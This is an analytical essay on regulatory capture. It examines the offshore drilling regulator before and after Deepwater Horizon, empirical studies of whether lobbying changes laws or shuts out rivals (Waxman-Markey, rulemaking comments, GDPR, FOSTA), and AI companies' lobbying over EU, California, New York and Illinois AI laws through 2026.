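The agency was already notorious. In September 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported on an office near Denver that accepted oil from companies in place of cash royalties and then sold it. About a third of the staff had taken gifts from oil companies, including two employees who together took gifts at least 135 times. Some of the staff had had sexual relationships with people from the industry.

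A second report came out in May 2010, a month after the explosion, and covered safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana. They had accepted hunting trips, meals and tickets to a college football game from companies whose platforms they inspected. One inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company. Investigators could not confirm a claim that inspectors had let company staff fill in the inspection forms. The gifts had largely stopped after the agency dismissed a regional supervisor in 2007 for accepting one.

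President Obama's national commission on the spill reported in January 2011. The Senate never approved subpoena power for the commission, so it could not compel testimony and relied on cooperation and on evidence that other investigators had gathered. It blamed the companies first, calling a "failure of industry management" the "clear root cause" of the blowout. But it found that the agency had been poorly equipped to catch their mistakes. In the Gulf, 55 inspectors covered about 3,000 facilities. Almost half of the inspectors who answered a departmental survey said they had not received enough training, and some relied on company staff to explain the equipment they were inspecting.

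The agency had also adopted many of its technical rules from the American Petroleum Institute, the trade group that had circulated the 1998 plan on climate science. The commission thought the institute could not be a reliable source of safety standards while it was also the industry's main lobbyist. The standards also had gaps. Hours before the blowout, the crew misread a negative-pressure test, which checks a well's seal by lowering the pressure inside and watching whether anything flows in. Neither the federal rules nor the industry's standards explained how to carry out the test or interpret the result.

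Oil companies had asked for some of this weak regulation. The agency had considered compulsory safety-management plans since 1991, but the industry preferred a voluntary scheme and largely got its way. When the agency proposed making a few parts compulsory in 2009, BP was among the companies that objected. The department made the whole programme compulsory within six months of the explosion.

None of this kept competitors out. Any qualified company could bid for a lease, and thin rules suited small drillers as well as BP. The public lost because the officials who approved drilling plans knew less about deepwater wells than the companies did and had to rely on their judgement. Officials can become dependent in this way without accepting gifts. Oil companies paid engineers much more than the government could, so the agency struggled to build its own expertise. Revenue also discouraged caution,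 because delaying a well cost the Treasury money immediately, while an accident prevented by the delay would go unnoticed.

### Was the agency doing what Congress wanted?

*Captured by Disaster?* (Carrigan, 2014), a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, disputes that industry had captured the agency. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) summarises his case. Carrigan argued that the scandalous behaviour was largely confined to the revenue office, which was separate from the safety offices in location and function. He also found that Congress had spent years scrutinising how the agency collected money and had given little critical attention to safety.

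His first point is right about Denver but not about Lake Charles, where inspectors accepted the gifts. Still, a different district office handled the Macondo permits, and nobody has traced the blowout to a gift.

Carrigan's second point is partly persuasive. He reasoned that if collecting revenue had been undermining safety, congressional oversight would probably have revealed it. Oversight might have missed the problem, however, because his own evidence indicates that legislators asked mainly about royalties and so were unlikely to learn much about well design. The same evidence does suggest that the agency neglected safety partly because Congress did. In 1995 Congress even waived some royalties to encourage deepwater drilling. Congress's role is a better defense of the agency's staff than of the industry, which could have got what it wanted from Congress instead.

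Hindsight also makes the agency look worse. In 2004 the U.S. Commission on Ocean Policy concluded that the industry's safety record and its regulation had improved significantly since a large spill off California in 1969. An inspector visiting the agency in 2009 would have found the same shortage of expertise, but also decades without a disaster on that scale in American waters.

Studying only disasters does not show how often a regulator's conflicting missions are harmless. Commentators blamed similar conflicts for the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2017) responded by combining a statistical analysis with a detailed study of the offshore agency, and concluded that giving a regulator other jobs is sometimes better than separating them. The national commission did compare American waters with European ones. From 2004 to 2009, deaths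 per hour worked offshore were more than four times as high in American waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. Britain and Norway had separated safety from licensing, but they also required companies to show that their own operations were safe, so the comparison does not establish how much of the difference came from the separation.

### Separation and merger

The Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service in 2010 and 2011. It moved royalty collection to a new revenue office, leasing to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, and safety oversight to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. In 2016 the department tightened its rules on well control and on exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The first Trump administration loosened the well-control rule in 2019, and the Biden administration restored parts of it in 2023.

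In 2025 Congress ordered 30 lease sales in the Gulf over about 15 years, the sort of instruction Carrigan had in mind. The following July the department merged the leasing and safety bureaus. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that Democrats and environmentalists said this reversed key reforms made after the disaster. Senior Democrats had asked for an investigation days before the merger, according to Northey and Stevenson (2026) in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*. The revenue office was not part of the merger, so the old agency has not fully returned, but the same officials are again responsible for both leasing and safety.

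In August 2026 the Interior Department proposed easing the Arctic drilling rules, the Trump administration's second attempt to do so, according to Anchondo (2026) in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*. The department's announcement, which Oil & Gas Online reprinted as *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*, promised to maintain strong safety oversight.

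Later that month Patteson (2026) reported in *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* that Matt Giacona, acting director of the new Marine Minerals Administration, was leaving for Halliburton, the oilfield services company that had cemented the Macondo well. Before joining the government he had lobbied for the offshore industry's trade association. Such moves are common partly because few people outside the industry and its regulator understand offshore drilling, so each recruits from the other.

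## Statistical studies: does lobbying change laws, and do laws keep rivals out?

Official inquiries usually follow a scandal or a disaster, so they are a poor guide to how often lobbying works. Economists and political scientists have tried to estimate how often it does from large sets of records, such as lobbying reports and public comments on proposed rules. Other researchers have measured what happened to small companies after a law took effect, but hardly anyone has studied both questions for the same law.

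### A climate bill and a betting market

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit them. The Senate never voted on it. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* reports that companies spent more than $700 million lobbying over the bill, about 14% of all federal lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010.

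Kyle Meng and a fellow economist, Ashwin Rode, published an estimate in 2019 of how much this lobbying changed the bill's chances. They first had to find out which companies expected to gain or lose, and they didn't want to rely on what the companies said. So they used a betting market, where people could bet on whether the bill would pass. The price of a bet showed how likely traders thought this was on any given day. Meng and Rode compared it with the share prices of companies that had lobbied. In simplified form:

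unusual change in share price = β × change in the odds that the bill passes

β is the fraction of its value that a company would gain or lose if passage went from impossible to certain. Suppose the odds of passage rise from 40% to 45% and an oil refiner's shares lag the market by 0.3%. The refiner loses 0.06% for each percentage point, so a rise from 0% to 100% would cost it 6% of its value, or $600 million if it is worth $10 billion.

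By this measure, the expected winners included General Electric and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and the expected losers included Marathon Oil, Ford, Boeing and Walmart (Gabbatiss, 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*). Companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying.

That is only a correlation between stakes and spending. To estimate influence from spending, Meng and Rode used a game-theoretic model in which companies lobby for their own benefit. The basic reasoning is that a company keeps spending until another dollar would bring back less than a dollar. The refiner with $600 million at stake gains $6 million from every percentage point it takes off the bill's chances, so its last dollars would have lowered those chances at a cost of about $6 million a point. emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*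 reports diminishing returns to lobbying, so earlier dollars would have achieved more.

The expected winners spent more than the expected losers, but the losers gained more influence per dollar. Overall, lobbying cut the bill's chances from 55% to 42%, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. Meng and Rode multiplied that 13-point drop by $467 billion, an earlier estimate of the worldwide damage from the bill's failure, to get a social cost of about $60 billion. In an earlier version, Rode reported a drop of up to 12 points and a cost of $45 billion.

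The model is the weakest part of this estimate. It assumes that companies know what their lobbying achieves and don't waste money, which made a result of no effect unlikely from the start. If companies lobby partly out of habit, or because their competitors do, the real effect is smaller than 13 points.

The betting odds could also mislead. In January 2010 a Republican won Ted Kennedy's old Senate seat, and the Democrats lost the 60 votes they needed to overcome a filibuster. This hurt the climate bill but also changed the outlook for health care and taxes, so share prices that week reflected more than climate policy. The study also covers only publicly listed companies and what they declared in official lobbying reports. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) lists less visible channels, including charitable gifts, undisclosed political spending and the mobilisation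 of employees. Counting those could raise or lower the estimate.

Even if lobbying did cut the bill's chance of passing by 13 points, the bill still had a 42% chance. Meng mentions the lost Senate majority, President Obama's decision to put health care first and the rise of the Tea Party as common explanations for its failure. Lobbying probably made the failure more likely, but nobody can say the bill would have passed without it.

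### What lobbyists can and can't change

Field experiments can test the effects of lobbying without a model of how companies behave. For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four with three working lobbyists in two state legislatures, to see whether the lobbyists' policy expertise influenced legislators. They found no evidence that it changed legislators' positions.

This experiment is better designed than Meng and Rode's study, but it tests only the most respectable part of lobbying, which is explaining a policy to a state legislator. Uber's messages and the French inquiry describe other methods, such as drafting amendments for a friendly member and negotiating with a minister's office. An experimenter can't randomly assign these methods or the prospect of a job after leaving office.

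In a 2024 working paper, Lowry and Volkova studied how share prices reacted when the Supreme Court ended the Chevron doctrine that June. Under the doctrine, courts had usually accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law, so the ruling weakened agencies. Share prices reacted worse for companies that had lobbied agencies than for others. Investors may have thought these companies' influence had lost some of its value. But companies lobby the agencies they depend on most, and some would have suffered from a weaker agency even if their lobbying had achieved nothing.

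### Comments on proposed rules

American agencies write much of the detail of federal law. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. Researchers can therefore compare the proposal, the comments and the final text, and software now lets them do this for far more rules than people could read.

Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies over ten years and used language models to match them to particular provisions. Agencies had taken wording directly from about 11% of the comments matched to provisions they changed, and from 26% of those matched to provisions they added. Human readers who checked a sample of these supposed borrowings agreed with 80% of them.

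These figures cover commenters of every kind, so they don't measure the influence of business in particular. The comments differed by group, with industry writing mostly about economic costs (63%), law firms mostly about legal authority (67%), and individuals about a wide range of concerns. Spangher and colleagues see this as support for the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's theory that well-funded participants dominate rulemaking because they write in terms that agencies are obliged to answer. But the figures show only that companies write this way, not whether agencies give in to them.

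Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, tried to test whether public comments influence rules at the Environmental Protection Agency. They split the agency's proposals into 12,243 separate duties, such as a deadline or a reporting requirement, and matched them to about 70,000 comments. The agency revised 69.0% of the duties that five or more commenters had discussed, compared with 51.5% of the rest.

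However, a controversial rule attracts more comments and may also change more for other reasons, such as a White House review or the threat of a lawsuit. When Fan and Yao compared duties within the same rule, the heavily discussed ones had 1.54 times the odds of revision, but the margin of error ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so there may have been no effect. Opposition also didn't seem to lead to more revisions than support. The agency revised 62.3% of the duties that somebody opposed and 68.3% of those that somebody supported.

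Fan and Yao also looked at 115 heavily discussed duties that the agency had altered. The change affected what companies had to do in 57 of the 70 cases where organisations had written most of the comments, and in 43 of the other 45. If companies had captured the agency, we would expect the opposite, but the evidence is poor because Fan and Yao had to guess from the titles of comments whether an organisation had sent them. Under a stricter method of guessing, organisations had written most of the comments on only four duties.

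Earlier research is also mixed. Fan and Yao cite a study by Jason and Susan Webb Yackee, who found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules but other commenters did not. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules by Love, who found that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no corresponding change to the rule. An agency's citing a comment is therefore weak evidence that the comment had any effect.

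### Which companies ask for strict rules

None of this work separates companies that support a rule from companies that oppose it. US lobbying reports name the issue but often leave out the company's position. Macedoni and Weinberger (2024), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, sorted about 3,000 reports by hand as for or against stricter regulation, then trained software on them to sort the rest.

In a 2026 article about the research, Macedoni and Weinberger report that a company at the 75th percentile of sales is 12 percentage points more likely to support strict rules than one at the 25th. The difference is larger in concentrated industries and where compliance costs are mostly fixed. Companies of any size with a lot of specialised machinery or debt tend to oppose regulation, presumably because they find it harder to adapt.

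Macedoni and Weinberger explain the pattern with a variation on the theory of raising rivals' costs. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a rule helps a large firm if it raises small firms' costs per unit by more than its own. Macedoni and Weinberger instead assume that a rule costs every firm the same. If that cost is fixed, such as the cost of a testing laboratory, the least profitable firms leave the market and the survivors share their customers. If the rule adds only to the cost of each unit, as a cigarette tax does, they expect companies of every size to resist it.

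Their main example is the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, supported it, while its smaller competitors R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought it. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris could more easily pay for the testing and paperwork, and it had less to lose from advertising limits because its brand was already the best known.

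The software sorted reports correctly 86 to 87% of the time, but the reports contain only what companies chose to tell the government. In the 2024 draft, ExxonMobil favoured stricter regulation in every case where its position was clear. That is hard to reconcile with a company lobbyist's taped statement that its support for a carbon tax gave it a talking point. Macedoni and Weinberger also don't test whether the large firms got the rules they asked for. They found that more small firms close when regulation in their industry increases, but say this does not prove that regulation causes the closures.

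### Europe's privacy law and the companies behind websites

Researchers can more easily study whether laws keep rivals out after a large change on a known date. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in April 2016, took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using people's personal data, and it applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans.

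Most websites use other companies' software to show advertisements, count visitors or play videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked these suppliers on more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect, the websites' use of suppliers fell by 15% for EU visitors. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%, because websites were more likely to keep the big ones.

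Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding up the squares. In this invented example, there are three suppliers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Websites using the large supplier | 600 | 580 |
| Websites using each of the two small suppliers | 200 | 135 |
| Large supplier's market share | 60% | 68% |
| Concentration index | 0.44 | 0.52 |

Total use has fallen by 15% and concentration has risen by about 17%, as in the study, yet the large supplier has fewer customers than before and has gained only relative to the others. Something similar may have happened to Google. In 2022, Christian Peukert and colleagues reported, from a separate study of more than 110,000 websites, that all the suppliers lost business after the law took effect, but Google lost relatively less and increased its share of the advertising and analytics markets.

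This can happen even if the law doesn't explicitly favour anyone. A website's owner can be liable for what its suppliers do with visitors' data, so it is safer to use fewer of them. Owners lose less by dropping an obscure advertising firm than by dropping Google, and a large supplier can afford lawyers to reassure its customers.

The effect was also partly temporary. The 17% figure covers only the law's first week, and the full working paper by Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes in use and concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018. They lasted only among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. Websites may have cut back in a panic and relaxed when no large fines arrived in the first few months.

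### Apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) make a much larger claim in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of them to disappear. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect.

Losing a third of the apps may have done little harm, because the Play Store was full of abandoned flashlight apps and games. The fall in new apps is more serious, because developers can't predict which apps will succeed, and some of those that never appeared would have been popular. Janßen and colleagues' economic model implied that, in the long run, the law would reduce both the use of apps and the benefit to consumers by about a third. They did not put a value on privacy, although NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*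 (2022) notes that European apps became less intrusive.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected within weeks that the study had no control group and had probably overestimated how many apps the law removed. The lack of a control group is a serious problem because many Play Store apps available in Europe are also available everywhere else, so it's hard to find similar apps that the law didn't affect. Google was also cleaning up the store in the same period, and by its own count it removed more than 700,000 apps in 2017 for breaking its rules. The timing still suggests that the law had some effect on new apps, because the fall came right after it started, but the law probably drove out less than a third of apps.

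### Venture investment

Jia, Jin and Wagman had a better comparison group. Their *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021) compares investment in young European technology companies with investment in similar companies in the United States and elsewhere. After May 2018, European companies made fewer deals and raised less money relative to the others. The trade publication AdExchanger, in *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR*, put the gap at 36%. The gap was widest for the newest companies, for those that depended on data and for those that sold to consumers.

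One would expect that pattern if the privacy law was responsible, so it is more convincing evidence than a general fall in investment would be. The gap was much smaller between the law's adoption in 2016 and when it took effect in 2018, which is a little strange because investors already knew it was coming. Perhaps they were waiting to see how strictly regulators would interpret it.

One weakness of the comparison is that American venture investment reached record levels in 2018, so European companies could have fallen behind partly because the Americans were doing unusually well. In an early draft, Jia and colleagues disclosed that one of the three, Wagman, had received support from Data Catalyst, a think tank on the data economy. Other researchers can check the result, though, because the deals are in commercial databases.

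### FOSTA and small websites

Facebook supported FOSTA, the 2018 US law on online sex trafficking, and critics suspected that the company wanted to burden smaller sites. Some sites did close services. Craigslist, the classified-ads site, shut its personal ads within days of the Senate vote, saying that it could not take the risk. It was one of the most visited sites in the United States but had only about 50 employees. Backpage, however, closed because federal agents seized it in April 2018, five days before President Trump signed the law, and prosecutors used older laws against it.

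Most existing measurements cover law enforcement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in June 2021 that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once. It also found that evidence had become harder to collect because advertisers had scattered across many sites and some platforms had moved overseas.

The law was rarely used, but it still led at least one large site to drop a whole service. There is no reliable estimate of how many small dating or classified sites closed because of it, or how many never opened. Such an estimate would be hard to make because the law took effect for every American site on the same day. That leaves only foreign sites for comparison, and some of the displaced advertisers moved to those. Facebook also began offering its dating service to Americans in September 2019, so a later fall in the number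 of small dating sites could have come from Facebook's arrival as easily as from the law.

### When a law helps companies that opposed it

Despite their faults, most of the privacy studies found that the law was harder on small and new companies than on large ones, at least for a while and in some markets. But Facebook had lobbied European governments against the law, as its own memo shows. In 2013 a volunteer project called LobbyPlag compared amendments proposed in the European Parliament with lobbyists' papers, and found passages copied from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce. The companies wanted looser rules, and nobody has found a large platform asking for stricter ones so that small companies would fail.

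The answer to the first of the four questions is that the large platforms did not ask for this law, and the answer to the third is a partial yes. An advantage that companies neither sought nor planned is a side effect. Calling it capture would make almost every law with a fixed compliance cost a case of capture, because a large company can nearly always bear such a cost more easily than a small one.

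Small companies are just as badly off whether a rule's burden on them was intended or a side effect, but the distinction affects what a government should do next. If large companies designed the rule to burden small ones, a legislature has reason to distrust all of it, including the parts that look harmless. If the burden is a side effect, the legislature can keep the rule's purpose and lighten the load on small companies. The European law already does a little of this through a narrow exemption from record-keeping for organisations with fewer than 250 employees.

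A defender of the capture theory could reply that the companies may have fought the law as a whole and still shaped its details in their favour. A rise in concentration cannot rule this out. Evidence for it would be a clause that burdens small companies and a document that traces the clause to a large one. Alternatively, large companies could defend the law now that they have paid to comply, which would fit Zuckerberg's 2019 call for other countries to copy it. If Facebook had set out to hurt its rivals and persuaded another country to adopt the European rules, that country's law could be a case of capture even though the original was not.

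The privacy studies also leave the fourth question open. They count lost apps, lost deals and lost suppliers but not the law's benefits. Some of those suppliers made money by tracking people without their knowledge, and driving them out was one of the law's purposes.

### Why one study rarely answers both questions

To find out whether lobbying works, a researcher needs cases in which it failed as well as cases in which it succeeded, but a bill that fails has no effect on the market. Waxman-Markey is useful to Meng and Rode because people were unsure whether it would pass. It didn't, so there are no closed factories or missing start-ups to count. The privacy law changed markets that economists can measure, but it passed only once, so there is nothing to compare its lobbying with.

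Lobbying records are also thin, since few legislatures note which side each group took on each bill. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, could study how bills fared in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin because those states do. Researchers could in principle match such records with later counts of new businesses, but the effect on entry might take years to appear, and by then other laws would have changed too.

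Singla (2023) has come closest to answering both questions. *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* used software to extract compliance costs from federal documents for all significant US regulations between 1970 and 2018. When these costs rose in an industry, small firms' sales, staff and profits fell, and large firms' rose. Singla also found that large firms generally oppose regulation but push for the rules that hurt small firms.

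If that holds up, it is the best statistical support so far for the narrow sense of capture. But it describes averages across hundreds of industries and nearly fifty years, so it doesn't show that the large firms' lobbying got any particular rule adopted. An agency might have issued the same rules without that lobbying.

State ride-hailing laws seem useful for studying both questions because dozens of states passed them within a few years, with licence fees ranging from nothing to $300,000, but there are not many companies to compare. Only Uber and Lyft operated nearly everywhere, and the few competitors that a fee might have deterred were mostly short of money. Researchers also need lobbying records to see who asked for a fee. In Virginia, the state's motor vehicle department proposed a large one, but a researcher who saw only the fee and the missing competitors would probably have concluded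 that Uber and Lyft had asked for it.

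## AI companies and AI law, 2023 to 2026: what has been documented

Who asked for what is usually clear in AI policy, unlike with Virginia's licence fee. AI companies have testified to legislators, published letters to governors and argued online about one another's motives. It is much harder to tell whether these efforts changed the law, or whether the laws keep rivals out, because the first American laws for the most powerful AI models only took effect in 2026.

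### What researchers have found

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with people who worked on AI policy in Congress, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. They showed each expert a table of the ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials discuss. For example, companies had published voluntary safety policies that could become the starting point for legislation. Experts named ordinary advocacy in 13 interviews and companies' influence over academic research in 10.

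Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, and most worried more about weak rules than about barriers to competition. Only three discussed competition. One said AI companies were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not succeeded in commercialising their products. Another thought such barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The first reason is now out of date. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after two profitable quarters.

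The interviews record informed opinion from a time when there was almost no AI law to capture. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone then working for a company that built general-purpose models, so the interviews leave out the views of the accused companies. The table may also have prompted interviewees to name things they would not have thought of themselves.

Birhane and colleagues identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and searched for them in 100 news articles published around four events: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They counted 249 instances. The most common were arguments that regulation is excessive or stifles innovation, and violations or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

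A count like this depends on what journalists chose to write about, and a summit is where executives are most likely to argue that regulation stifles innovation. Treating that argument as capture also assumes it is wrong. The other common category, breaking the law, is different from changing it. The 249 instances show that the press reported a lot of this conduct, but not how often it worked.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge argue that technology sold as protection can also reduce a company's legal obligations. Some techniques help a company avoid an existing law. A messaging service that encrypts messages so that it can't read them has little to hand over when the police or a regulator asks. Other techniques affect future laws. When a company tests its own models and publishes the results, it gives legislators a reason to rely on voluntary standards. Yew and Judge do not claim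 that the techniques fail to protect people, and they leave open whether companies adopt them to reduce their obligations. Because the paper catalogues possible effects, it can help raise suspicions about a company but is less useful for confirming them.

Law scholars often say that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because companies know much more than regulators, an argument that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) repeats. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested one part of this argument. They collected public comments on 40 federal consultations about AI, dropped the very short and mass-produced ones, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical information, their comments should have contained the most evidence.

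Business comments cited fewer sources than those of most other organisations. A business comment of average length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited between nine and ten. Universities cited research papers at roughly eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which usually speak for the same industries, cited laws and court cases at more than three times the businesses' rate. Companies may therefore leave the formal argument to their associations.

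Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone are probably not how companies capture regulators. That seems right, but they measured what people sent, not whether officials acted on it. A company that can meet officials privately also has less need to cite evidence in its written comments.

### OpenAI's licensing proposal

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits, arguing that future models could do serious harm.

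A licence is close to what Stigler thought an established firm would want, and critics said so at once. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of two other AI companies of lobbying for regulatory capture by spreading fear. Meta was letting anyone download its models for free, and would have been one of the companies most inconvenienced by a licence. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture because they also serve the accuser's interests.

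OpenAI answered that it did not want licences for small developers. In a post the week after the hearing, it said companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. It did not say where the threshold should be.

OpenAI was less enthusiastic about regulation in Europe. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had told European officials the year before that GPT-3, then its main model, was not in itself a high-risk system. This does not strictly contradict the Senate testimony, because a company can believe that future models need a licence and present ones don't, but holding both positions was convenient for OpenAI.

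Congress never created the agency, and OpenAI stopped asking for it. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the federal government protect companies from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation. Two months later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released models would be "disastrous". If OpenAI had proposed the licence to shut out rivals, it abandoned that plan quickly. Political convenience may explain both positions, because Washington was worried about AI in 2023 but by 2025 was much more worried about China.

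### The European AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the main fight over general-purpose models came in 2023. According to Yew and Judge, Google had told the Commission that privacy-protecting techniques would make it difficult to comply with the draft's data requirements or to give regulators direct access to datasets. This may well have been true, but accepting it would have let a company reduce a regulator's access by choosing a particular technology.

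Smaller companies lobbied too. Cédric O, a former French minister, was involved in founding the French start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have spared it from some of the rules. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed brought up his case independently. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding requirements. They said this would give European companies a chance against American ones. Critics saw O as a former official using his connections to weaken a safety law.

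The final EU AI Act kept binding rules. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, and it places the heaviest duties on the developers of those models. Developers who publish their models openly are exempt from some of the lighter duties, but not the heaviest. The obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that industry had tried to stretch the open-source exemption and the computing threshold. Industry had the access to do so, since 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the Commission held in 2023 were with companies and their associations. But an exemption for open models helps universities and tiny start-ups as well as Meta, and many of them asked for it, so the clause is poor evidence of capture by any one of them.

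### California's first attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced a bill called SB 1047. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe.

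OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle national security risks. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, contrasts the companies' resistance with their eagerness to cooperate with voluntary federal testing, for which they largely supplied the expertise.

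Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to drop a proposed state agency from the bill and to have the state punish companies mainly when a disaster had happened or was imminent. The legislature made most of these changes. In August the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain.

*网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认"幕后推动"AI法案* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports in detail on a long post from December 2026 in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described his part in the bill. He wrote that he thought Newsom would almost certainly veto it unless at least one large AI company was neutral. He drew up several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with Wiener's team, drafted most of the letter proposing amendments, and phoned the governor.

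In 2024, some safety advocates thought Anthropic had weakened the bill, while opponents of regulation thought it had kept the bill alive, and both could be right. Amodei also wrote at the time that legislators should not be too prescriptive too early because the science of testing models was very new. Yew and Judge cite this as an example of a company using the immaturity of its own field to argue for lighter rules.

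Most small developers could never spend $100 million on a model, but many built products on models that Meta had released for free. They feared that Meta would stop releasing them if it could be liable for what strangers did with them. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, organised a letter against the bill from more than 100 of them. Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, and so that someone who adapted a model became responsible for it only after spending at least $10 million. The amendments dealt with the direct burden on small developers but could not guarantee that Meta would keep releasing free models.

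Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when a small, specialised model could be just as dangerous. He was complaining that the bill spared small developers, whereas the usual worry about capture is that regulation will burden them and protect large companies.

### The laws that passed, and whom they exempt

Wiener introduced a more modest bill, SB 53, in 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, follow them, and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, arguing that it would require what responsible companies already did. OpenAI did not endorse it and asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to European or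 federal standards.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Start-up investors lobbied against it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said it was too broad and that its fines could threaten smaller companies. Its sponsors replied that it did not apply to smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the legislature's leaders agreed to model much of it on California's law and lower the fines. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support.

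| Law or bill | Main threshold | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, heaviest duties for general-purpose models | More than 10^25 training operations | Applies since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
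| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | More than $100 million in computing costs | Rewritten before taking effect |
| New York RAISE Act, as agreed with the governor | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

New York's change from a computing-cost test to a revenue test matters to start-ups. A company that raises $2 billion from investors and spends $300 million on computing before it sells anything would fall under the first version of the law but not the second. The drawback for safety is that a company with no customers can still train a dangerous model. California partly deals with this by requiring every developer above its computing threshold, whatever its revenue, to report serious incidents and publish some information about new models.

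Companies just above a revenue threshold are still worse off than the largest companies, as Twitter and Reddit would have been under Facebook's 2021 plan. But even if compliance cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $500 million in sales would spend only 1% of its revenue on it. That is unlikely to deter anyone from entering a market where training a competitive model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

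Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. In his December post, Amodei said Anthropic had played a key role in passing it and called it the strongest law in the country. He said the company had also pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. The post shows that Anthropic was among those who asked for the Illinois law. Amodei's claim about the company's influence deserves the same caution as the Uber managers' reports of their own victories in France, since a chief executive answering critics of his safety record has a reason to take credit.

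### The accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation of capture. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

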